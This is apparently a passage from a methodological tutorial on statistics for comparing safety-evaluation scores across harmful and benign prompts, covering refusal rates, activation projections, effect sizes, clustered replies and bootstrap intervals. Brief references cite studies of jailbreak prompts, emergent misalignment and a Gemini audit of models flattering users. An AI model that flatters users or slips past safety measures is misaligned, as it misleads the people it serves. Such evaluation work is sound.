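# Comparing safety metrics across prompt categories in language model evaluations: effect sizes, bootstrap intervals and classification thresholds

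## The scores, the prompt categories and the sample behind them

Developers and researchers test language models for safety by sending them prompts and scoring the results. The prompts usually come in labelled categories: harmful requests, benign requests, and often borderline requests that sound dangerous but are not. A metric gives each prompt one number, its score. When harmful prompts score higher on average than benign ones, an analyst may want to report the gap as a finding about the model, or to use the score as a detector by choosing a threshold and flagging every prompt that scores at or above it.

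The evidence is a batch of prompts, often between ten and a few hundred. Scores vary within each category, the categories overlap, and a different batch would have given different numbers. The statistical methods for dealing with this are mostly old and fairly simple. Many mistakes happen earlier, in deciding what a score measures and what counts as one observation.

### Output metrics and internal metrics

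The refusal rate, the simplest output metric, is the share of a model's replies that decline the request. Each refusal scores 1, each answer scores 0, and the rate is the mean. The result depends on how refusals are identified. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, searched the replies for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, used a second language model as a judge to label each reply to 100 harmful prompts as a refusal or compliance. The label also depends on the judge's instructions. Those in *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) treat harmful help as harmful even with a disclaimer, so a reply that apologises and then gives the recipe counts as harmful, whereas phrase matching would probably count it as a refusal.

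Judges can also give numeric scores. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a judge rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100 and counted coherent answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. The judge used only about ten distinct values, so the misalignment rate mostly reflected how often it gave one particular score below 30.

An internal metric is calculated from the model's internal computation rather than its reply. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model that Nadaf studied has 48 layers, and each activation has 5,120 entries. A direction is a list of the same length that defines a line through the space of possible activations, such as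 the line from typical benign activations towards typical harmful ones. The usual way to find that direction is to average the activations of some harmful examples, subtract the average for some benign ones, and rescale the result to length one. A prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto the direction, calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

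$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}} \rVert}, \qquad s(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ and the two $\mu$ are the averages. For example, if the vectors had two entries instead of 5,120, an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) would give a score of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6.

*Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) applies such projections to posts about self-harm and to control posts, and reports Cohen's d, the difference between the two means in standard deviations. Companies also use scores of this kind. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on activations from a middle layer to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their results informed the probes Google deployed in public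 versions of Gemini.

A raw gap of 0.5 between two harm projections means little unless the layer, the token position, the source of the direction and the scaling are known. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the projections of harmful prompts in a 32-layer Llama model stay near zero up to about layer 8, rise through the middle layers, and end at roughly 0.4 or more. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, kept the layer fixed and compared two ways of condensing a prompt's tokens into one list of numbers, taking either the largest value across tokens or the last token alone. The resulting directions were 73 degrees apart. The scaling also differs between the papers, since *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* divides by the length of the activation, which keeps every score between −1 and 1, and Llorente-Saguer does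 not.

Internal and output scores can also conflict for the same prompt. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the last token of the user's instruction group mainly by whether the instruction is harmful, even for harmful instructions that the model answers. A few tokens later, at the end of the input, they group by whether the model will refuse. So a projection may separate two categories that have similar refusal rates.

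### The prompts in hand and the prompts they stand for

If a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful prompts, its refusal rate on those prompts is exactly 90 percent. Usually, though, the analyst wants to know how the model responds to similar harmful prompts in general, which makes the 100 prompts a sample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in an evaluation as random draws from an infinite, unseen super-population. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Anthropic's plain-language version of the same work, calls this population a "question universe". *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance on AI evaluation from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy as performance on the broader population of similar questions. Estimates of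 generalized accuracy are more uncertain because they also depend on which questions happened to be included in the set, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Evaluation prompts are not really drawn at random. People write them or copy them from a public collection, so the population they represent depends on who wrote them and why. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two public sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were more similar to one another than the real queries were, scoring 0.18 against 0.057 on a measure of shared vocabulary. Kaur notes that ordinary traffic is not attack traffic, which the benchmarks might resemble more closely. Still, no formula for statistical error accounts for this kind of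 mismatch between benchmark prompts and real use.

Benign prompts need as much care as harmful ones. Llorente-Saguer stripped the closing punctuation from every prompt because the harmful prompts in AdvBench all end in a full stop and the everyday instructions in Alpaca, the main benign source, mostly do not. Otherwise, a rule that checked for a full stop would have separated the two categories almost perfectly. "Benign" can also mean either an Alpaca instruction or one of the 250 prompts in XSTest that superficially resemble harmful requests, so any measured gap between the categories is specific to the two sources compared.

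### Twenty invented scores

The calculations from here on use a small, invented data set of ten harmful and ten benign prompts, with one score for each prompt. The score represents a projection onto a direction fitted earlier on other prompts, with higher values on the harmful side.

| Category | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.9, 1.4, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.5, 2.7, 3.1, 3.4, 3.9 | 2.40 | 0.92 |
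| Benign | 0.1, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.9 | 1.40 | 0.83 |

The categories' scores overlap a good deal. Seven benign scores are above the lowest harmful score, 0.9, and seven harmful scores are below the highest benign score, 2.9.

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their category's mean. To calculate it, we square each score's distance from the mean, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of scores, and take the square root. For the harmful prompts, the squares add up to 7.62, dividing by 9 gives 0.85, and the square root is 0.92.

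The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation of the means the analyst would get by repeatedly drawing new batches of the same size. The analyst can estimate it from one batch by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of prompts. This gives 0.92/√10 = 0.29 for the harmful category and 0.26 for the benign one. For scores of 0 and 1, the formula simplifies to $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of prompts, so a refusal rate based on 90 refusals in 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.03.

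*RAS* (2026), which scores prompts by how closely they align with a model's refusals, directly tests the square-root rule. It drew batches at random from a pool of 200 safe prompts, a thousand times, and recorded each batch's mean score. With one prompt per batch, the means had a standard deviation of 0.0528; with eleven, it was 0.0150. The rule predicts 0.0159, and drawing without replacement from a limited pool accounts for part of the difference. Scores for jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past refusal, varied nearly three times as much as those for safe prompts. Their means were therefore less precise at the same batch size, with a standard deviation of 0.0415 for eleven prompts.

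A confidence interval uses the standard error to give a range for the true mean, which is the mean over the whole wider set of prompts. With many prompts, a 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed mean. With ten, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so the usual correction (Student's t distribution) raises the multiplier to 2.26. The interval for the mean score on harmful prompts is 2.40 ± 0.66, or 1.74 to 3.06.

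The "95 percent" refers to coverage, which is the share of repeated studies in which the interval contains the true mean. Coverage describes the procedure, since any single interval either contains the true mean or misses it. Actual coverage can be lower than 95 percent. An analyst who used 1.96 with batches of ten would get about 92 percent, even if the scores followed a perfect bell curve. Miscounting the observations can reduce coverage much more.

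### Independent prompts, matched pairs and clusters

In an independent design, the simplest kind, each prompt is sampled separately and no harmful prompt is paired with a benign one. The twenty invented scores have this design.

A matched pair consists of a harmful and a benign prompt that share most of their wording or subject. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, assembled 450 such pairs, each on one topic and in a similar form of request. Adapting a malicious program for unauthorized use and analysing it during an authorized investigation, for example, call for much the same vocabulary. Topic and phrasing push both scores of a pair up or down together, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared push. The unit of analysis becomes the pair, and its datum is the difference between a harmful score $H$ and a benign score $B$:

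$$\operatorname{Var}(H - B) = \operatorname{Var}(H) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(H, B)$$

Miller uses this identity for two models that answer the same questions, and it applies unchanged here. The gain depends on the covariance term, so there is none unless the paired scores rise and fall together. The pairs must also come from the way the prompts were written. Sorting the two invented lists and subtracting rank by rank gives ten differences between 0.8 and 1.2, whose mean has a standard error of 0.04. The formula for independent categories gives 0.39, and the tenfold improvement is entirely an artefact of the sorting.

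A score that orders prompts well within pairs is not necessarily a good detector, because a detector in use gets one prompt at a time, with no partner to compare it with. In Schwarz's main set of 70 pairs, the harmful request scored higher than its partner in 83 to 93 percent of pairs, depending on the model, but the ranges that held the middle 80 percent of each category's scores overlapped.

Clusters arise when many prompts come from one template or are paraphrases of one another. Forty prompts that ask for a threatening letter to forty different recipients probably score alike, and the fortieth adds little to the first few. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to safety benchmarks, is the design effect,

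$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

where $m$ is the average number of prompts per cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. If $\rho$ is 0, every prompt counts in full. If it is 1, each cluster counts as a single prompt. Small correlations already hurt: 250 prompts from ten templates, 25 from each, with $\rho$ at 0.1, have a design effect of 3.4 and carry about as much information as 74 independent prompts. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error roughly tripled once the calculation allowed for clusters.

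The design affects every later step of the analysis. For example, the bootstrap estimates sampling variation by drawing new samples from the observed one, and when the design includes pairs or clusters, it must draw them whole.

### Ten generations from one prompt

People most often overlook clustering when one prompt has several replies. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so sending one prompt ten times can produce ten different texts and ten different judge scores. Those scores still belong to one cluster, so they are not ten independent data points.

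Nadaf points out that ten replies to the same prompt share its difficulty, its topic and its pull on the model, so they are not equivalent to replies to ten different prompts. Treating them as if they were leaves the mean unchanged but always makes the standard error too small, by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of replies per prompt. In one of Nadaf's test batteries, 5,200 judged replies came from just 8 distinct prompts. In the invented data, copying each harmful score ten times leaves the mean at 2.40 but reduces the standard error from 0.29 to 0.09, because the formula counts 100 rows even though no prompts were added. Sampling ten replies has the same effect on an internal score, because the projection at the end of the prompt is fixed before the model writes anything and is therefore identical for all ten.

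For output scores, Miller splits the variance of the mean into two parts. With $n$ prompts and $K$ replies to each,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{nK}$$

where $x$ is a prompt's own long-run average score and $\sigma^2$ is the variance among replies to one prompt. More replies shrink only the second term. The differences between prompts remain, and only more prompts reduce those. The safe procedure is to average the replies to each prompt and enter that average as the prompt's one score.

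*The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter or agree with their users, treats 8,830 responses as independent in its tests, although they come from 350 prompts that recur across models and settings. Responses to the same prompt had a modest correlation of 0.171, which gives a design effect of 5.15 and an effective sample of about 1,716. The audit discloses this problem and reports that its published intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. On the normal approximation, a nominal 95 percent interval that narrow covers the true value only about 61 percent of the time. The direction of the audit's main effects held in a test at the level of prompts.

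Biologists call the same mistake pseudoreplication and have argued about it for years. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* explains that two blood samples from each of twenty rats give forty observations, but the sample size is still twenty. In *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018) surveyed animal studies in which researchers treated the parents and measured the offspring. They found pseudoreplication in 46 percent of the studies, and only 22 percent had clearly replicated the right unit.

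Repeated generations do show how the model behaves on one prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compares the labels of single replies from a small Llama model with the majority label over 20 replies to the same prompt. The two agreed 92.5 percent of the time, so a single reply would give the wrong label for about one prompt in thirteen.

Reports cause confusion when they mix rates per prompt with rates per reply. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. The card lists 4 problem cases among 328 prompts, with five replies sampled for each prompt, which gives a rate per prompt. Users receive replies, but the rate per reply can't be calculated because the card doesn't give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640 sampled.

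The twenty invented scores avoid these complications because each prompt has one score, and no prompts are paired or share a template. The analyst still has to find out how large the gap of 1.00 is relative to the spread within each category, and how uncertain it is with only ten prompts in each. For the detector, the analyst has to decide where to put a threshold when no cut separates the two lists of scores, and whether the threshold that looks best on these twenty prompts will work as well on new ones.

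## Measuring the gap between two categories

The mean harmful score in the invented data is 1.00 above the mean benign score. If every prompt scored within 0.1 of its category's mean, the two categories' scores would not overlap. If scores ranged from −50 to 50, the same gap would be barely noticeable. Most effect sizes, which measure how large a difference is, therefore compare the gap with the spread of scores inside each category.

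### Cohen's d

Cohen's d is the difference between the two category means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Pooling combines the two estimates of spread into one and assumes that both categories have the same true spread.

$$s_p = \sqrt{\frac{(n_H-1)s_H^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_H+n_B-2}}, \qquad d = \frac{\bar{x}_H - \bar{x}_B}{s_p}$$

The numerator under the square root is the sum of the squared distances between each score and its category's mean. The harmful prompts contribute 7.62 and the benign ones 6.20, for a total of 13.82. Dividing by 18 gives 0.768, and the square root is 0.876. So d is 1.00/0.876 = 1.14, and the means are a little over one standard deviation apart. If the scores in both categories were normally distributed with equal spread, a harmful prompt with an average score would score higher than about 87 percent of benign prompts.

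The standard deviation of all twenty scores together is too large (0.995) because it includes the gap between the categories. Dividing the gap by it is an easy mistake to make, and gives a "d" of 1.00. When the categories are the same size, this ratio can never exceed 2, however far apart their scores are.

When the spreads differ, as they did between jailbreak and safe prompts in *RAS*, pooling makes d depend on how many prompts each category has. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 for jailbreak prompts and 1 for safe ones, and the gap is 2. With equal numbers of prompts, d is 0.89. With 10 jailbreak prompts and 90 safe ones, the same model and metric give 1.52, because the safe prompts count for more in the pooled standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends Glass's Δ when the spreads differ substantially. It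 divides the gap by the standard deviation of one named category, usually the baseline. With safe prompts as the baseline, it is 2.0 for either mix.

All of this assumes that the direction used to compute the scores was fitted to other prompts, as it was for the invented data. Fitting it to the same twenty prompts would inflate d.

### The small-sample correction

On average, d from a small batch is too large because it divides the gap by an estimated standard deviation. Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and two batches estimate it as 0.8 and 1.2. Those estimates average 1, but dividing a true gap of 1 by each gives d values of 1.25 and 0.83, which average 1.04.

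Hedges (1981), in *Distribution Theory for Glass's Estimator of Effect Size and Related Estimators*, worked out the exact size of this bias for normally distributed scores. It depends only on the true effect and the degrees of freedom, which for a pooled standard deviation is the total number of prompts minus two. The exact correction involves gamma functions, but Hedges gives an approximation that is accurate to within 0.00033 from 10 degrees of freedom upwards:

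$$g = d \times \left(1 - \frac{3}{4\,df - 1}\right)$$

For the invented data, df is 18, the correction factor is 1 − 3/71 = 0.958, and g is 1.09. The exact factor, 0.95765, gives the same g to two decimal places. Researchers now call the corrected value Hedges' g, but Hedges used a plain g for the uncorrected one, so g in older papers may refer to the uncorrected value.

With five prompts in each category, the uncorrected d is about 11 percent too large on average. With a hundred in each, the excess is below half a percent. The correction also makes the estimate vary less from batch to batch, because it multiplies d by a factor below one. It matters most when averaging d over many small batches. Hedges points out that averaging biased estimates keeps the bias, so adding studies only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. For a single batch of twenty, the correction of 0.05 is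 tiny compared with the sampling error, which should be shown with an interval.

### Counting pairs: AUC and Cliff's delta

The other common approach ignores distances and looks only at order. The AUC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a plot used in choosing thresholds. Counting pairs gives the same number as measuring the area.)

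Ten harmful and ten benign prompts make 100 possible pairs. The lowest harmful score, 0.9, is above three benign scores, and the next, 1.4, is above five. The counts for the other eight harmful scores, in ascending order, are 7, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10 and 10. The counts total 80, so the AUC is 80/100 = 0.80. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher minus the share in which it scores lower, or 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. It equals 2 × AUC − 1, so it gives the same information on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference.

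When both categories follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, d determines the AUC. Take a random harmful score $H$ and a random benign score $B$. Their difference is also normal. Its mean is the gap between the category means, and its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ², because the two draws are independent. The harmful prompt wins whenever the difference is above zero, so

$$\text{AUC} = P(H - B > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

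where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a given value. For d = 1.14 this is Φ(0.807) = 0.79, very near the 0.80 from counting. Lakens works through a strikingly similar case, with ten ratings for each of two movies, means 1.00 apart and d = 1.13. He also arrives at 0.79, under the name "common language effect size". His verbal description of the formula contains an extra division by two, but his result matches the version above.

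A single outlier can change d substantially without affecting the AUC. If the highest harmful score in the invented data were 13.9 instead of 3.9, as might happen with one very odd prompt, the gap between the means would double to 2.00. But d would fall from 1.14 to 0.73, because the outlier would raise the pooled standard deviation to 2.73. The AUC would remain 0.80, because that prompt already scored higher than every benign one.

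Skewed scores cause a milder form of the same problem, because a long tail affects both the mean and the standard deviation. Taking logarithms of positive scores changes d but not the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. This gives the AUC an advantage for judge scores, where nobody knows whether the step from 20 to 30 is as big as the step from 80 to 90.

Rank-based measures such as the AUC also handle ceilings better. Suppose the metric could not go above 2.5, so that the top five harmful scores and the top benign score all became 2.5. The raw gap would shrink from 1.00 to 0.73. The spread would shrink too, and d would be 1.09, close to its original value only because the two distortions happen to offset each other here. The five new ties would lower the AUC by half a point out of 100, to 0.795.

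The AUC reaches its maximum of 1 once every harmful prompt outscores every benign one, and it stays there even if the gap then grows tenfold. For categories that hardly overlap, d and the raw gap still reflect the size of the difference, while the AUC no longer does. With only ten prompts per category, an AUC of 1 can also occur quite easily by chance. When the categories overlap and the shape of the score distributions is in doubt, the AUC is the safer main result to report.

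### Two denominators for matched pairs

A matched design gives the analyst a choice of spread. One option is the spread of scores within each category, as before. The other is the spread of the differences within pairs, and the effect size that uses it usually carries the label $d_z$. If both categories have standard deviation $s$ and the scores in a pair have correlation $r$, then

$$s_{\text{diff}} = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}, \qquad d_z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-r)}}$$

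$d_z$ is 0.71 times d when the paired scores are uncorrelated, equal to d at a correlation of 0.5, 1.58 times d at 0.8, and 2.24 times d at 0.9. For example, if two categories had the invented data's gap and pooled standard deviation but were made of matched pairs with a correlation of 0.8, d would be 1.14 and $d_z$ would be 1.80.

Both figures are correct, but psychologists have argued over which should be the default. Lakens reports the objection that $d_z$ overstates the effect, since pairing makes a gap easier to detect but no larger. He accepts this objection when results must be compared across study designs, and generally recommends dividing by the average of the two standard deviations, with Hedges' correction. But he defends $d_z$ for questions about differences within pairs. In his movie example, the same twenty ratings give an effect size of 1.13 if they come from two separate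 groups and 1.50 if ten people each rated both movies. An effect size of 1.13 corresponds to a 79 percent chance that a random rating of the better movie is higher than a random rating of the other, while 1.50 corresponds to a 93 percent chance that a given person prefers the better movie.

For safety prompts, the choice between the two effect sizes mostly depends on what the score is for. The within-pair figure suits a study of whether harmful intent raises the score when topic and wording are nearly constant, while the ordinary d suits work on a detector. In the hypothetical matched data above, the harmful prompt would outscore its own partner about 96 percent of the time but a random benign prompt only 79 percent of the time. Reporting the within-pair figure simply as "d = 1.80" could lead readers to expect a much better detector than they would get.

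The same ambiguity arises without any pairs. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, asked 13 language models to judge 847 moral dilemmas from an online forum. The forum had found the poster at fault in 53.6 percent of cases, while the models did so in 39.6 percent on average, and they report d = 1.64 for the difference. Dividing 14 percentage points by 1.64 implies a standard deviation of about 8.5 points. Individual yes-or-no verdicts have a standard deviation of about 49 points, so the denominator must be the spread of average rates across the 13 models. That denominator is reasonable for measuring how consistently models are more lenient than people. Dividing by the standard deviation of individual verdicts instead would give a d of about 0.3.

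### Refusals and other yes-or-no scores

When each response is scored 0 or 1, a single rate summarises the scores in each category. Suppose a model refuses 18 of 20 harmful prompts and 4 of 20 benign ones. The refusal rates are 0.90 and 0.20, so the rate difference is 0.70. Cliff's delta for these scores is also 0.70, and the AUC is 0.85. Both pair-counting measures therefore apply to refusals without modification.

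The odds ratio compares the number of refusals per answer in the two categories. The odds of refusal are 18 to 2, or 9, for the harmful prompts and 4 to 16, or 0.25, for the benign ones, so the odds ratio is 36. The refusal rate is only 4.5 times as high for the harmful prompts, but readers tend to take the odds ratio to mean "36 times as likely to refuse". The odds ratio is also unstable in small batches. If the model refused all 20 harmful prompts, the calculation would involve dividing by zero. The usual correction adds half a prompt to each of the four counts and gives about 150, so two more refusals would roughly quadruple the odds ratio.

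Cohen's h compares the rates after stretching the scale near 0 and 1:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

Here h is 2.50 − 0.93 = 1.57, and its largest possible value, for rates of 1 and 0, is 3.14. The transformation stretches the scale near 0 and 1 because the standard error of a rate is largest at 0.5 and shrinks toward either end. After the transformation, sampling error is roughly the same everywhere, so equal values of h are about equally easy to detect with a given number of prompts. Moving from 0.50 to 0.55 gives an h of 0.10, while the same 0.05 increase from 0.94 to 0.99 gives 0.29.

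Recent safety papers use h for such comparisons. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested guardrail models, which classify prompts as safe or unsafe before the main model sees them. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0 percent of prompts from public collections and 33.8 percent of newly written ones, and Young reports the difference as h = 1.30. *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models will produce rhetorical fallacies, compares refusal rates for direct requests and for the same kind of request in other framings. Between the direct and "coach" framings, h was 1.17 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 1.22 for GPT-5.5, but 0.00 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

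A zero like that needs the rates beside it. A model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing would both have an h of 0.00, and only the rates distinguish them. (*DeflectBench* describes some of its models as rarely refusing, which suggests the second explanation.)

### When the denominator collapses

An analyst can also apply Cohen's d to refusals, but the result becomes erratic when most prompts in a category get the same score. If a model refuses 19 of 20 harmful prompts and 1 of 20 benign prompts, d is 4.0. If it refuses all 20 harmful prompts instead, d rises to 6.0. If it also refuses no benign prompts, both standard deviations are zero and d is undefined. Across these three cases, the difference in refusal rates goes from 0.90 to 0.95 to 1.00.

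The analysis can also produce a tiny denominator. Pairing the invented scores by rank, the mistake described earlier, leaves differences with a standard deviation of only 0.125, so $d_z$ is 8.0.

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reports an even larger effect. Dwivedi and Soni had five language models sort 200 news articles into four topics, with between zero and eight worked examples in the prompt. They measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed articles and wrong labels. A small Llama model scored 0.525 with no examples and 0.866 with two, an improvement they report as d = 10.98. They advise caution with this number because, they explain, the model failed so consistently without examples that the variance was close to zero, which made the ratio extreme. They add that d assumes normally distributed scores and that these had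 two peaks, so the value shows only that the normal model does not apply.

The caution is sensible, but the explanation is probably wrong. A gap of 0.341 and a d of 10.98 imply a standard deviation of 0.031. When a model labels roughly half of the articles correctly, its right-or-wrong scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is close to the maximum possible. The 0.031 figure is close to the standard error of the F1 score, which is 0.033 when calculated from the paper's interval for the no-example condition.

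The paper's result for Google's Gemini Flash Lite also suggests that Dwivedi and Soni divided by standard errors instead of standard deviations. The model improved by 0.036, with d = 1.70 and a p-value of 0.23, meaning that a change at least that large would occur about 23 percent of the time if the examples had no effect. With 200 articles per condition, a true d of 1.70 would put the gap at about 17 standard errors, and the p-value would be practically zero. Calculated from right-or-wrong scores for single articles, the Llama improvement would have a d of about 0.8, which is still substantial.

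A standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so four times as many articles would roughly double a "d" calculated from it, even if the model's behavior stayed the same. An effect size should instead settle towards a fixed value with more data. A reader can often catch this mistake by dividing the reported gap by the reported d and checking whether the result is a plausible standard deviation for individual scores.

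### Small, medium and large

Many papers describe a Cohen's d of 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced these labels for planning studies, because researchers choosing a sample size must state how big an effect the study should be able to detect and often have no idea. Cohen (1992) uses the same three levels in a short primer.

When Cohen proposed the labels, he called them arbitrary and thought the exercise dangerous, since people might take "large" as an absolute when he meant it relative to a field. But he argued that all conventions are arbitrary and that these were at least reasonable. He based them on his impression of the effects that behavioural scientists typically find, and intended them for cases where researchers had no better basis for judging an effect's size. Lakens is stricter and accepts them only for findings so new that there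 are no related results to compare them with.

Some language model research arguably fits that description, because safety metrics are new and scales differ from paper to paper. A shared vocabulary at least stops authors from calling a d of 0.15 a dramatic separation. The labels are also harmless when used for their original purpose, planning a sample size.

As descriptions of results they do much worse. Effects in psychology mostly come from people who differ in many ways that the researcher can't control, whereas an internal metric often uses a direction that someone constructed precisely to pull harmful and benign prompts apart. Beating 0.8 is then no great achievement. Nor does 0.8 make a usable detector, as the normal model shows:

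| d | Label | AUC | Correct in each category with a cut halfway between the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Small | 0.56 | 54% |
| 0.5 | Medium | 0.64 | 60% |
| 0.8 | Large | 0.71 | 66% |
| 1.14 (invented data) | Large | 0.79 | 72% |

A "large" effect can therefore leave a third of harmful prompts below the cut and a third of benign ones above it.

The opposite mistake, dismissing a difference because its effect size is small, is more worrying for safety. If a change to a model raised its rate of harmful replies from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, there would be ten times as many harmful replies, but h would be 0.14, which falls short of "small". Lakens gives a similar example from medicine, an intervention that reliably lowers suicide rates with a d of only 0.1.

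Authors use different cut-offs for h. *DeflectBench* follows Cohen and starts "large" at 0.8, while Young starts it at 0.5 and calls that a standard convention. In *DeflectBench*, Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rates differed by an h of 0.58 between direct requests and ones framed as manipulation. The paper calls this difference medium, but it would be large under Young's cut-off.

A better yardstick would be the distribution of effects found in comparable studies. *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions* (Glaser, Kang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to build one. This looks feasible for refusal rates on standard prompt sets, but it seems premature for projections, which papers calculate in such different ways that a combined distribution would not mean much. Until such distributions exist, reporting the AUC or the two rates is more informative than calling the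 gap "small" or "large".

### The raw difference beside d

Even when calculated correctly, d depends on both the gap and the spread, and the spread depends heavily on which prompts the analyst chose. If a second analyst used the same metric on much more similar prompts and found the same gap of 1.00 but half the standard deviation, d would be 2.28 instead of 1.14. This matters in practice because Kaur found that benchmark prompts resemble one another more than real queries do. If the raw difference is reported next to d, readers can see that the gap is the same in both studies and only the spread differs.

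Hedges shows that measurement error also pulls d towards zero, because it adds to the spread within each group. If a share $r$ of the variance within categories comes from real differences between prompts and the rest from noise, the observed d is the noise-free value times $\sqrt{r}$. For example, if a judge's scores would have a d of 1.14 without noise, and noise makes up 36 percent of the variance when each prompt gets one reply, the observed d is about 0.91. Averaging ten replies per prompt cuts the noise variance to a tenth and raises d to 1.11, while the expected raw difference stays at 1.00. So two teams with the same model, judge and prompts could report different effect sizes because one sampled more replies per prompt.

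Raw differences can't be compared across metrics with different scales. Comparing a gap of 1.00 between projections with a gap of 12 points on a judge's scale from 0 to 100 requires a standardized or rank-based measure. For refusal rates, the raw difference is preferable, because a rise from 20 to 90 percent is clear without standardizing.

A report can give the two means, the two standard deviations and the number of prompts in each category in one line. A reader can use these to recalculate d for independent categories, apply the correction or switch to a different denominator. Calculating the AUC requires the individual scores, which for twenty prompts fit on one more line.

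## Putting an interval round the gap

Another batch of ten harmful and ten benign prompts could easily have given a d of 0.7 or 1.6 instead of 1.14. An interval shows how much variation to expect. It is simple to calculate for a single mean, but d is a ratio of two estimates that both vary from batch to batch. Many analysts therefore use the bootstrap, which works for almost any statistic and needs no formula. However, it has faults with ten prompts per category, as simple arithmetic shows.

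### The bootstrap, step by step

For two independent categories, the procedure is:

1. Draw ten scores at random from the ten harmful ones, putting each back before the next draw.
2. Draw ten scores from the ten benign ones in the same way.
3. Calculate d from the two new lists.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the 10,000 values of d, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the interval.

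One draw from the invented data might include the harmful score 2.5 three times and 1.8 twice, and miss 1.4, 2.3 and 2.7. Suppose the benign draw includes 0.5, 1.3 and 2.2 twice each and misses 0.8, 1.5 and 2.9. The new means are 2.44 and 1.28, the pooled standard deviation is 0.81, and d is 1.43. Another draw would give another value of d, and the spread of the 10,000 values serves as an estimate of how much d would vary across real batches.

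The analyst draws prompts from each category separately because the study fixed the number of prompts in each. Drawing from all twenty together would sometimes produce six harmful prompts and fourteen benign ones, which would add variation the study did not have.

Using more resamples reduces only the noise from the random drawing. With 1,000 resamples, the lower end of the interval for the raw gap typically moves by about 0.03 from one run to the next, and with 10,000 it moves by about 0.01. A million would make the endpoints almost perfectly repeatable, but the interval would be no narrower, because the data would still come from only ten harmful and ten benign prompts.

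### Drawing pairs and clusters whole

The resampling unit has to match the design. When prompts are matched in pairs, the analyst resamples whole pairs, keeping both scores together. Resampling the two categories separately would discard the correlation within pairs and usually make the interval for the raw gap too wide. When prompts are clustered by template, the analyst resamples whole templates with all their prompts, including both harmful and benign versions if a template has them.

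Nadaf's test battery, for example, has 5,200 replies to 8 prompts. The units to resample are the 8 prompts, and resampling the replies instead would give a tiny, meaningless interval.

Researchers have studied effect sizes less for clustered data than for independent groups. In *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for Multilevel Standardized Effect Size*, Lai (2020) compared 17 formula-based and bootstrap intervals for a standardized difference between clustered groups. The best bootstrap intervals had better coverage than the formula-based ones for both normal and non-normal data.

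For a mean or a rate, clustering doesn't require resampling. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which, apart from a minor small-sample adjustment, is

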